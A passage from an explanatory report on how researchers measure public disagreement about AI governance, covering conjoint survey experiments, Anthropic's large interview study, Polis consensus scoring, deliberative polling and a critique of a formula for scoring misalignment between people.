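The preference for government is also fragile because it varied across the three sets of questions each person saw. Compared with the first set, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three is only 2.9 points, the preference in the first set was less than 1 point. Respondents may have come to favor government rules more as they thought about them, or the earlier questions may have influenced them. The preference for safety showed no such trend.

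### Who wanted safety most

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who thought its consequences were unpredictable also preferred safety more strongly, as did those who expected it to affect them badly. Some of the disagreement over what regulation is for may therefore come from different forecasts. Left-right ideology made little difference. Attitudes to international cooperation mattered, as one would expect, only for the choice between national and international rules. People who opposed giving up sovereignty to solve global problems had essentially no preference between the two, while those who accepted it clearly favored international rules.

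Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elites, and the gap in favor of government was 8.6 points larger. They hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

The elite result could partly reflect nationality. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample, compared with about 13 percent in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes a large share of Indian and Chinese respondents, who had the weakest preference for safety overall. Chinese respondents also showed the same pattern as elites, combining a weak preference for safety with a strong one for government. Comparing elites with other people in the same country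 would show how much of the difference is due to class.

### How many people chose innovation?

A marginal mean of 56 percent understates how often respondents chose safety over another goal. In some pairs, both proposals aimed at safety, so one safety proposal won and the other lost whichever the respondent chose. These pairs pull the average toward 50 percent.

If the computer had drawn every feature independently, half of the pairs would have tied on the objective. But the survey platform never showed two identical proposals. For any one proposal there are seven different ones to pair it with, and three of the seven share its objective, so the objective tied in 3/7 of pairs, or about 43 percent. If *s* is the share of respondents who chose safety in the other 4/7, then

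0.563 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × *s*)

and *s* is 0.61. When a pair set safety against innovation, respondents chose safety 61 percent of the time and innovation 39 percent. The same calculation gives 69 percent for safety in Britain, 65 percent in the United States, 53 percent in India and 51 percent in China.

Citizens preferred safety to innovation by 61 to 39, which means that two randomly chosen people facing such a pair of proposals would disagree nearly half of the time. If the effects of the three features add up, as they roughly do in this experiment, the most popular of the eight proposals (safety with international government rules) would beat the least popular (innovation with national company rules) by only about 66 to 34.

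Some of the 39 percent were probably not dissenting. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, and about four in ten failed an attention check that asked them to ignore a question about news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". The tendency to pick the first proposal doesn't bias the safety result, because safety appeared equally often in the first and second proposals, but it shows that many people weren't weighing every feature.

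Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent studies and closely reproduced their published results, but found that a large part of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. Random answers split evenly, so they make a population look more divided than it is. If a fifth of the choices between safety and innovation were random, the rest would have split 64 to 36. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded people who failed the attention check, the preferences became only slightly stronger, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain most of the choices for innovation.

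### Does the average show what a majority wants?

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) proves that the average effect of a feature can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even when everyone answers consistently. This can happen because the average combines how many people prefer something with how much they care about it.

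Suppose Ruth always picks the proposal that aims at safety. Omar and Lena look first at who writes the rules, then at whether the rules are national or international. They consider the objective only if the two proposals match on both, and then they pick innovation. So two of the three prefer innovation, other things being equal.

Suppose each of them sees many random pairs in which one proposal aims at safety and the other at innovation. In a quarter of these pairs the other two features match, and Omar always picks innovation. In the rest he decides by those other features and picks the safety proposal half the time. Overall he picks safety in 37.5 percent of the pairs, as does Lena, while Ruth picks it in 100 percent. The average is 58 percent for safety, close to the 61 percent in the real experiment, even though two of the three people prefer innovation.

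Abramson and colleagues offer a method for calculating the highest and lowest share of people who could prefer a feature, given the average. Similar reasoning can be tried on the 61 percent, assuming that nobody answers at random and that each person leans the same way on the objective whatever the other features are. The share who prefer safety could be anything from 38 to 98 percent. At the low end, 38 percent insist on safety while everyone else leans slightly toward innovation. At the high end, nearly everyone leans slightly toward safety and a few people insist on innovation. Britain is the only one of the seven countries where the lower limit is above half, and only slightly.

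The low end seems unlikely because it would require most people to care more about who writes the rules and where they apply than about what the rules are for. But the small average gaps on those two features don't rule it out, because strong but opposite views about government would cancel out in the average.

Defenders of conjoint experiments accept this arithmetic but think the average is more useful. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. Hardly any would vote on that basis, since real candidates differ in ways that matter more. The average effect of right-handedness would correctly be near zero, even though a large majority preferred it. On this view, the 12.5-point gap predicts how much average support a proposal would gain by switching its objective from innovation to safety, against a rival drawn at random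 from the same set. It doesn't measure the increase in the proposal's chance of winning a vote, or the margin by which people who prefer safety outnumber those who don't.

*Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) distinguishes between using a conjoint experiment to uncover people's preferences and using it to estimate what makes a proposal more likely to be chosen, and argues that the two purposes call for different quantities. This suggests why the two sides talk past each other. A legislator drafting an AI bill has good reason to want the average effect, but someone measuring disagreement needs to know how many people prefer each outcome. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents each saw only about five pairs that set safety against innovation, which is too few to classify individuals reliably, especially if some answers are random. A direct question would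 classify them better, despite the problems of wording.

The average can also change with the mix of proposals in the experiment, a problem that de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai have studied. All eight combinations appeared about equally often here, including some that few governments would propose, such as international rules for innovation written by technology firms. The mix probably matters less than usual for the safety result, because safety was worth about the same number of points whichever features came with it. But real bills also differ in cost, effect on jobs and the party proposing them. If the experiment had included those features, safety might have decided fewer choices.

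### Are governments out of step with their citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude there is a "systematic misalignment between dominant regulatory approaches and citizen preferences". By misalignment they mean a gap between policy and public opinion, whereas Kierans and colleagues mean conflict between people's goals. They describe the American approach as combining innovation, company self-regulation and national rules, the least popular of the eight combinations. China's approach combines rapid innovation with state control at the national level. The European Union's approach combines safety, public authority and international cooperation, the most popular combination.

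These rankings combine responses from all seven countries, but a fairer test compares each approach with the choices of the people who live under it. In the fitted model, Chinese respondents choose China's approach, innovation with national government rules, over a random alternative 57 percent of the time. Their favorite combination, safety with national government rules, gets 58 percent. China's policy differs from the seven-country average on international cooperation, but it matches what Chinese respondents said they wanted. Some of them may have been wary of criticizing their government in a survey, so the match could be less close than it looks.

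Germany is the only EU member in the experiment, and its respondents' favorite combination is the one that Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to the EU. The claim that policy is misaligned with public preferences fits the United States best. American respondents choose the combination that represents their country's approach 40 percent of the time and their favorite combination 60 percent of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from the objective, because Americans only slightly prefer government rules to company rules and are indifferent between national and international ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, which also supports the claim of misalignment in the United States.

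"Systematic" is therefore too strong, because the result holds clearly in only one of the three powers, and there mainly on one of the three features. Respondents also judged three-line proposals rather than any country's actual laws, and they had to choose one from every pair. Their ratings were much less divided than their choices. Across all seven countries, the least popular combination averaged about 4.5 out of 7, slightly on the side of support, and the most popular averaged 4.8.

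## What do interviews and group deliberation reveal that surveys miss?

In the surveys and experiments described so far, respondents chose among options written by researchers. They could not propose a different future or say that their answer would depend on the circumstances. Interviews and group discussions let people do both, but someone then has to sort thousands of differently worded answers into categories before they can be counted.

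### Eighty thousand interviews

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts questions based on the researchers' goals, and the researchers finalize them. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers.

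The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or something the person valued. Classifiers that also ran on Claude then categorized the answers, assigning each person one main hope and any number of concerns. The table shows the six most common of each.

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
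|---|---|---|---|
| Better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Decline of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak governance | 14.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

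The follow-up questions revealed why people wanted what they first asked for. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would give them, they talked about their families. One office worker in Colombia said that AI had let her cook with her mother instead of finishing tasks. A survey that listed "efficiency" as an option would have recorded that people wanted it, but not why. Coding the interviews still required choosing between categories, though. Someone who wants to work faster to get home earlier could count under work or under free time, probably depending on how far the interviewer pressed.

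The magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you", and most answers were personal. Only 9.4 percent mainly wanted AI to solve social problems, a category that includes curing diseases. In the Anthropic Public Record, which listed curing diseases as an option, 48 percent of Americans put it in their top three. Similarly, 6.7 percent of the interviewees raised existential risk (the danger that AI escapes control or wipes out humanity), but this doesn't mean that the other 93 percent would accept the risk, since they may have been thinking about everyday tasks such as email.

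Interviews show which worries come to mind without prompting, while a survey list also picks up worries that people report only once someone mentions them. In the Public Record, Anthropic found that 64 percent of Americans ticked job loss as a fear, while 22 percent of interviewees raised jobs or the economy unprompted. Nationality doesn't explain the gap, since the figure for North American interviewees was only 25 percent. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain much of it either, because 54 percent of Americans who used AI at work every day ticked job loss.

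### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic's central finding is that hope and alarm coexisted within individuals and "didn't divide people into camps." The researchers paired each of five hopes with a matching fear, such as emotional support with emotional dependence, and checked how often the same person raised both.

Sixteen percent of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit, and 12 percent mentioned dependence as a harm. If the two were unrelated, about 2 percent (0.16 × 0.12) would mention both. Since 22 percent mentioned at least one, 6 percent (16 + 12 − 22) must have mentioned both, about three times as many as expected by chance. Across the five pairs, the overlap was 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce.

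That rate is three times the baseline, but 10 of the 16 percent who valued emotional support did not mention dependence. The average correlation across the five pairs was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that exactly the same people raise the hope and the fear. People who raised a hope were therefore more likely to raise the matching fear, but most people who raised emotional support or dependence raised only one of them.

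The link was weakest for economic gain and economic displacement, with a correlation of 0.16. Anthropic's figures imply that about 8 percent of people mentioned both, 20 percent mentioned only the gain and 10 percent only the displacement. So optimists and pessimists about jobs and income are more often different people. Interviewees also speculated most on this subject. *What do you want from AI?*, a Hybrid Horizons newsletter commentary that draws on the study's appendix, gives an average correlation of 0.20 when people described their own experience and 0.07 when they described what they expected. If that pattern holds generally, people will look less ambivalent about AI's distant future than about the chatbots they already use.

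In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people whose work AI had sped up the most worried more about losing their jobs than people with smaller speed-ups. People whom AI had slowed down were also worried, including some artists and writers who found it unhelpful but expected it to take their customers.

### How much of the ambivalence comes from the interview?

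Everyone in the study was an active Claude user, and 67 percent had a positive view of AI overall. People who refuse to use AI or want governments to halt it probably don't have Claude accounts, so the interviews could hardly have found a group of committed opponents, however large that group might be in the population.

The questions also encouraged people to mention both sides. After describing their hopes for AI, people were asked how that vision could go wrong, and dependence is an obvious answer for someone who had just described AI as a comfort. Anthropic also excluded people who skipped the question about concerns, some of whom may have had only hopes. Talkative people mention more hopes and more fears, so the two would overlap somewhat even if they were unrelated. Researchers could check for this by comparing mismatched pairs, such as the hope of learning and the fear of displacement.

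Anthropic acknowledges that the sample and the order of the questions may have influenced the result. It argues that an effect of the interview alone should be roughly uniform, but the overlap differed between the five pairs and between groups of people. It adds that people who valued emotional support worried about depending on it, although enthusiasts might have been expected to defend the use they hoped for.

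The interview probably didn't produce the whole pattern, as the reply shows, but it could still have inflated every figure. If it multiplied each overlap by 1.5, the true range would be about 1.1 to 2.0 times the baseline, and the pairs would still differ as they do now.

The overlaps would vary between pairs in any case, because the more common a topic is, the less its overlap with another can exceed chance. Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time, so people who worried about losing time could mention saving it at most twice as often as average. The table gives this maximum for each pair. Its percentages count mentions anywhere in the interview, so some differ from those in the earlier table.

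| Hope | Share | Matching fear | Share | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 50% | Losing time to checking and extra work | 18% | 2.0 × baseline |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliable AI | 37% | 2.7 × baseline |
| Learning | 33% | Decline of thinking skills | 17% | 3.0 × baseline |
| Economic gain | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% | 3.6 × baseline |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 6.3 × baseline |

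Emotional support has the largest overlap, but it also has the highest maximum possible overlap. Economic gain has the smallest overlap despite having the second-highest maximum, so a low maximum can't explain the result. The contrast between work and the other subjects is therefore better supported than the claim that people in general have mixed feelings.

Anthropic's own model asked the questions, sorted the answers and picked out quotations, although staff reviewed the quotations before publication. A classifier that assigns labels too readily would find extra hopes and fears in the same long transcripts, exaggerating the overlap between them. Independent coders could estimate how often this happens by labeling a sample of the interviews.

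### The same word, different wishes

Researchers at Oxford made that kind of comparison on a smaller set of answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). They reanalyzed PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote two to five sentences on how an AI language model should behave. One researcher coded the answers by hand, a language model coded them separately, and a second person coded a tenth of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two humans scored 0.49, and a human and the model scored 0.55 on the same sample. The model agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but it assigned labels more liberally.

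Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and nobody asked for the opposite. No other value reached 25 percent. But when people explained what they meant by truth, they wanted different things. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side presented so they could judge for themselves, and others wanted unpopular facts that they thought AI companies were suppressing. Someone in the first group and someone in the last would both tick "truthful" on a survey, then object to the same answer about vaccines for opposite reasons.

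Participants disagreed about other requests. Fifteen percent brought up whether AI should seem human. Of those, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent did not and the rest had mixed feelings. Eleven percent brought up guardrails, with 65 percent of them in favor and 23 percent against. Anthropic's interviews show a similar split, with 11.7 percent of interviewees worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8 percent that it was too permissive or agreeable.

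Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale turned these splits into a controversy score, which divides the smaller of the positive and negative counts by all mentions. Its maximum is 0.5, for an even split. With 131 people for a human-like AI, 76 against and 22 mixed, the score is 76/229, or 0.33. Guardrails score 0.23 and truthfulness 0. The score does not reflect how many people raised a subject. "Spiritual life" scored 0.5 because one participant asked for it and one rejected it, so the researchers concentrated on the controversial values with more mentions.

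Many participants attached conditions, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A forced choice between two chatbots would record a disagreement between the person who wrote that and someone who wants a warm companion, but a setting that users can change would satisfy both. No such setting could settle a dispute over halting AI development, because Ruth and Omar would both have to live with the same outcome.

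Participants spent a median of 13 minutes on the whole survey and wrote about 40 words on this question, so the answers show what came to mind first. The answers also may not match what people choose. In two of the 50 conversations the researchers checked, a participant preferred the answer with the most factual errors.

### Voting on each other's statements

Polis, an online tool that governments and civic groups have used around the world, lets participants write the statements that others vote on. An organizer sets a topic, people submit short statements about it, and the other participants can agree, disagree or pass. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It estimates the missing votes, places people on a map so that those who vote alike are close together, and groups them by their position on the map.

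The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, written by the organization that maintains Polis, describes these groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. Nobody has to state an age or a party. The software then looks for statements that every group tends to accept, using a measure that The Computational Democracy Project calls group-informed consensus. For each group *g*, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

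P(*g*) = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates over all groups. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keeps a few votes from producing an extreme result.

Suppose a conversation about AI has a large group A and a small group B.

| Statement | A agrees | B agrees | All voters | Score |
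|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt AI until it is proven safe | 89 of 98 | 3 of 18 | 79% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Companies must publish safety tests | 69 of 98 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

The halt is more popular overall, but the rule on safety tests scores much higher because both groups accept it. A large group can't make a statement rank first by outnumbering the rest.

The same formula gives a statement with no votes a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the halt's score. One agreeing vote in each group raises it to 0.44. Readers of a ranking therefore need the vote counts too, especially since, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, most participants vote on only a few statements. According to Small and colleagues (2021), Polis is also more likely to show statements that are new, that help to place people on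 the map or that could build consensus. Scores from different conversations also aren't comparable. If 70 percent of each group agree, the score is 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the lowest level of agreement in any group instead of the product of the groups' levels, much like the Rawlsian rule of judging an outcome only by how the worst-off fare. The two measures can rank statements differently. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other has a higher product than one with 65 percent in both, but a lower minimum.

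How the researchers define the groups probably matters more. That paper's experiments used demographic groups, based on traits such as age, religion and party. Suppose 60 percent of every age group supports a halt and 40 percent strongly opposes it. The lowest agreement in any age group is then still 60 percent, despite the large bloc of opponents. Polis would probably find that bloc because it groups people by how they vote.

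Both measures are designed to find agreement, so a high score for the best statement gives little information about how much people disagree on the rest. John Nelson (2026) argues in *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that where one group's gain is another's loss, people can agree about AI ethics only on "the tamest of terms". A statement that AI should benefit humanity would score very well in Polis. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* also reports that observers have asked whether Polis measures opinion or is meant to create consensus, particularly since participants may see results while they are still voting.

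### What changes when people talk

Nelson also argues that people's views of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, so a poll captures only their views at the time. Deliberative polling tries to measure that change. Organizers survey a sample meant to represent the population. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the discussions. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40 to 52 percent among those who deliberated and from 40 to 45 percent in the control group. News or time could explain 5 points of the rise, and the deliberation would account for the other 7.

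In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this design for a debate on a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

A month later the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum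 on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same shift. Neither account gives percentages from before and after the discussions.

A shift like this clarifies the disagreement but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Before the discussion, Lena might say yes to an agent that pays her bills and Ruth might say no. Afterwards, both might say yes if they have to approve each payment. They would then agree on a product they hadn't considered before, but could still disagree about an agent that pays without asking.

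The companies involved make or use AI agents, and the reported result suits them. Universities and nonprofits vetted the briefing material, which reduces the risk of one-sided information but doesn't widen the agenda. Meta lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions leave little room for the view that companies should not be building agents at all.

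*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested ways of preparing people for group discussion. It measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions on a policy in each group, before and after the discussion. The distance shrank by 0.56 points in groups whose members had first reflected with an AI's guidance, by 0.45 in groups given a static form of preparation, and by 0.37 in the remaining groups.

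The gap between the extremes can shrink while a group stays just as divided. Suppose five people rate their support for a halt at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 before a discussion, and at 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 after it. The gap falls from 6 points to 4, but two people are still on each side, and each pair now agrees exactly. On some measures of polarization, the group would score as more divided than before.

People can also change their minds without changing the group's average. Suppose Ruth, Lena and Omar rate a halt at 6, 3 and 2 out of 7 before a discussion and at 3, 6 and 2 after it. The average and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings stay the same, but Ruth and Lena have swapped places. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies this reshuffling, which it calls opinion mixing, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of people whose order is unchanged minus the share whose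 order has reversed, so it runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (complete reversal). Here two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 0.33. A low tau suggests that people's positions were less settled than a stable average would imply.

Discussion within a country may not bring countries closer together. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in an earlier forum on generative AI, but Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that each country deliberated separately. The results can show how opinion moves within Nigeria or Turkey, but not how it would move if Nigerians and Turks deliberated together.

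*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance. The organizers of a global assembly on the pace of AI would have to decide what its members read beforehand. That would be harder than briefing people on a state law, because experts disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be, and a briefing that favored one forecast could decide the vote before deliberation began.

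## How can misalignment between people be calculated?

Researchers can reduce people's answers about what they want to one number, such as the chance that two people picked at random want incompatible things. This makes it easier to compare countries, years or questions. But the number also depends on which answers researchers decide are in conflict, and how badly. For one American poll about AI, defensible choices give scores as far apart as 0.22 and 0.66.

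### A measure of controversy

The method comes from research on online arguments. *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, 2017) defines controversy for a particular population, whereas most computer scientists had treated it as a fixed property of a topic. Its measure, contention, is the probability that two randomly selected people in the population hold conflicting stances. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) reports that climate change was contentious among American adults but not among American scientists.

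In the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union, Leave won 51.9 percent of the vote and Remain 48.1 percent. Two randomly drawn voters conflict if the first voted Leave and the second Remain, or the reverse, so the probability of conflict is 2 × 0.519 × 0.481 = 0.499. With *k* stances the probability can't exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for two stances. Jang and colleagues divide by this maximum so that every misalignment score falls between 0 and 1. Britain's score is 1.00 after rounding, while the score for Gibraltar, where 95.9 percent voted Remain, is 0.16.

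People with no stance count as conflicting with nobody. When the researchers applied the measure to polls, they counted "no answer" as having no stance. A topic that most people have never heard of therefore gets a low misalignment score, even if the few who know about it disagree completely.

Contention can also be high when little is at stake. In 2015, millions of people looked at a photograph of a dress that some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. An online poll about it had a contention score of 0.88, not far below the referendum's. Jang and colleagues therefore added a separate measure of importance, the share of the population that a topic affects. They tested how well both measures ranked controversial Wikipedia articles above others. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, contention alone scored 0.649, the same as an existing method.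 Multiplying contention by importance raised the score slightly, to 0.660.

### Goals and conflicts between them

Kierans and colleagues adapted contention in a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They replaced stances with goals, allowed the population to include AI systems as well as people, and let each agent care more about some questions than others. The table lists the parts of their model.

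| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person or an AI system | Ruth |
| Problem area | A question on which agents have goals | How fast to develop AI |
| Goal | What an agent wants in that area, with at most one goal per agent | A halt until AI is proven safe |
| Null goal | No goal in that area, which conflicts with nothing | Someone who has never thought about the question |
| Conflict value (*c*) | From 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones | 1 for a halt and a race |
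| Importance weight (*w*) | From 0 for an agent who doesn't care to 1 for one who cares as much as possible | 0.9 for Ruth |

To score one problem area, a researcher takes every pair of different agents, finds the conflict value for their goals, and averages the results. With *n* agents, there are *n* ways to pick the first and *n* − 1 ways to pick the second, so

score = (sum of *c* over all ordered pairs) / *n*(*n* − 1)

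Suppose Ruth and a friend want a halt, Omar and a friend want a race, and Lena has no goal. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to draw two people in order, and 8 of them pair someone who wants a halt with someone who wants a race. If those goals conflict fully, the score is 8/20, or 0.4. Lena then decides she wants regulation. If regulation conflicts fully with both other goals, another 8 draws count and the score doubles to 0.8. If its conflict with each is only 0.5, the extra draws count half and the score is 0.6.

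When all goals in an area are mutually exclusive, a researcher only needs to know how many people hold each one:

score = (sum of 2 × *n*₁ × *n*₂ over all pairs of different goals) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who hold the two goals. The sum leaves out the null goal. The preprint's formula includes it, apparently by mistake, which would count people without a goal as in conflict with everyone else. In a large population where everyone has a goal, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the sum of each goal's squared share of the population.

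Kierans and colleagues define a conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible, but they also use it to measure the degree of conflict. A score of 0.4 could therefore mean that 40 percent of pairs conflict completely, or that 80 percent of pairs conflict by half. Compromise looks much more promising in the second case.

### How importance enters the score

Kierans and colleagues combine several problem areas by first multiplying each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(*w*₁ × *w*₂). They then average the results over all pairs in each area, and finally average over the areas.

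One example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. The system's suggestions save the customer time when ordering groceries. Late at night, they lead the same customer to buy clearance holiday items, then feel guilty and seek refunds. For food, the customer wants convenience at a low price, while the retailer wants profit. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, while the retailer wants to clear its stock. The recommender is meant to maximize the value of every checkout.

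For food, the customer has a weight of 0.8, the retailer 0.9 and the recommender 1.0. For household goods, their weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 respectively. The customer and retailer have a conflict of 0.5 over household goods, so their weighted conflict is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32. The table shows the calculation for every pair.

| Pair | Food: conflict | Food: weighted | Household: conflict | Household: weighted |
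|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The overall score is the average of 0.09 and 0.42, or 0.26. The three parties are more aligned over food than over household goods, but this result follows from conflict values that the researchers chose without asking any customers or retailers.

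Once the score is weighted, it is no longer the chance that two agents disagree. In this example, every pair conflicts to some degree in both areas. A weighted score of 0.42 could come from mild conflict over something people care about intensely, or from total conflict over something they care about moderately. Jang and colleagues' separate figures for contention and importance would distinguish these two cases.

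### What the simulations show

Kierans and colleagues simulated populations of up to 1,000 agents. When they assigned three mutually exclusive goals at random, the misalignment score settled at about 0.67 as the population grew, whether there was one problem area or five. The score rose with more goals, to about 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. It was highest when agents were split evenly among the goals. Problem areas with conflict values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 together scored about the same as a single area with a value of 0.5.

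These results follow from the formula. They show that the score behaves as its designers intended, but they can't show whether it matches any real disagreement.

Some of the simulations' lessons also depend on their settings. Kierans wrote in an article for general readers, republished by Stuff (2025), that conflict is highest "if everyone wants something different". That holds in the simulations because all goals within an area conflicted equally. But regulation might instead lie halfway between a halt and a race, conflicting with each at 0.5. A large population split evenly among the three goals would then score 0.44, while one split evenly between a halt and a race would score 0.50. Losing the people in the middle would make the population more misaligned, even with fewer goals.

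Kierans and colleagues also found that cutting one group's weight to zero "effectively eliminates misalignment" in that area. This is true if there are only two groups. If there are four equal groups with mutually incompatible goals, cutting one group's weight to zero leaves the other three in conflict, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

Their other case study covers pedestrians and self-driving cars in eight problem areas, such as collisions, red lights and speed. They took the cars' weights from the penalties in a driving simulator and estimated the pedestrians' weights themselves. They found low misalignment at almost all mixes of cars and pedestrians, even with every conflict value set to 1, because most of the weights were low. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, these weights give a score of 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but only 0.11 for all eight areas together.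 The average doesn't show that the pedestrians care a great deal about being hit and very little about the rest. A researcher could likewise make disagreement over AI look smaller by adding questions that hardly anyone cares about.

### The highest possible score

Two people with opposite goals score 1, because the only pair that can be drawn is in conflict. Ruth, Omar and Lena would also score 1 if each had a different, incompatible goal. Both scores exceed the limit given by Kierans and colleagues, who say the score for *k* mutually exclusive goals is always below (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.67 for three.

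The limit was correct for the contention model, which allows the same person to be drawn twice. People don't conflict with themselves, so drawing the same person twice lowers the score. With two opposed people, the chance of drawing a conflicting pair is even, so the score before rescaling is 0.5. An early workshop version by Kierans and colleagues used the same rule. The 2025 version requires two different agents but keeps the old limit.

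The paper's own appendix contains the correct formula. When *n* agents are split evenly among *k* goals, the score is

*n*(*k* − 1) / *k*(*n* − 1)

With two goals, this gives 1 for two people, 0.56 for ten and 0.5005 for a thousand. The values fall towards 0.5 as the group grows, but the appendix treats 0.5 as the maximum. The simulations were unlikely to reveal this mistake because randomly assigned goals give an expected score of exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* for any group of two or more, and the experiment with an even split used 1,000 agents.

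The error matters for small groups but hardly affects national surveys. Three governments with three incompatible positions on an AI treaty would score 1, while their populations could score at most about 0.67 on the same question. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the governments were more divided than their citizens, when part of the gap came from the small number of governments.

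Scores also depend on the number of answers a survey offers. An even split between two exclusive answers scores 0.50 in a large population, and an even split among four scores 0.75. The workshop version mentions rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, as Jang and colleagues did, but a rescaled score can drop when a small group adopts a new goal. A population split 50–50 between two goals gets a rescaled score of 1. If 2 percent of people then adopt a third goal, leaving 49 percent on each side, the rescaled score drops to 0.78 because the maximum unscaled score is higher with three goals, even though the main dispute has barely changed.

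### Scoring Americans' views on AI

The 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute provides real preferences to try the model on. According to the institute's summary, 17 percent of respondents chose "never" for expert-level AI, 40 percent chose "halt until safe" and 5 percent chose "as quickly as possible", which leaves 38 percent for all other answers.

If all four groups conflict fully with each other, the score is

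1 − (0.17² + 0.40² + 0.05² + 0.38²) = 0.66

But "other" isn't a goal. If those people have the null goal, three conflicts remain:

2 × (0.17 × 0.40 + 0.17 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.19

Most of this comes from conflict between people who say "never" and people who want a halt until AI is safe. Both groups would stop development today, so a conflict value of 1 seems too high. Lowering the value to 0.2 cuts the score by seven-eighths, to 0.08, although no respondent has changed an answer.

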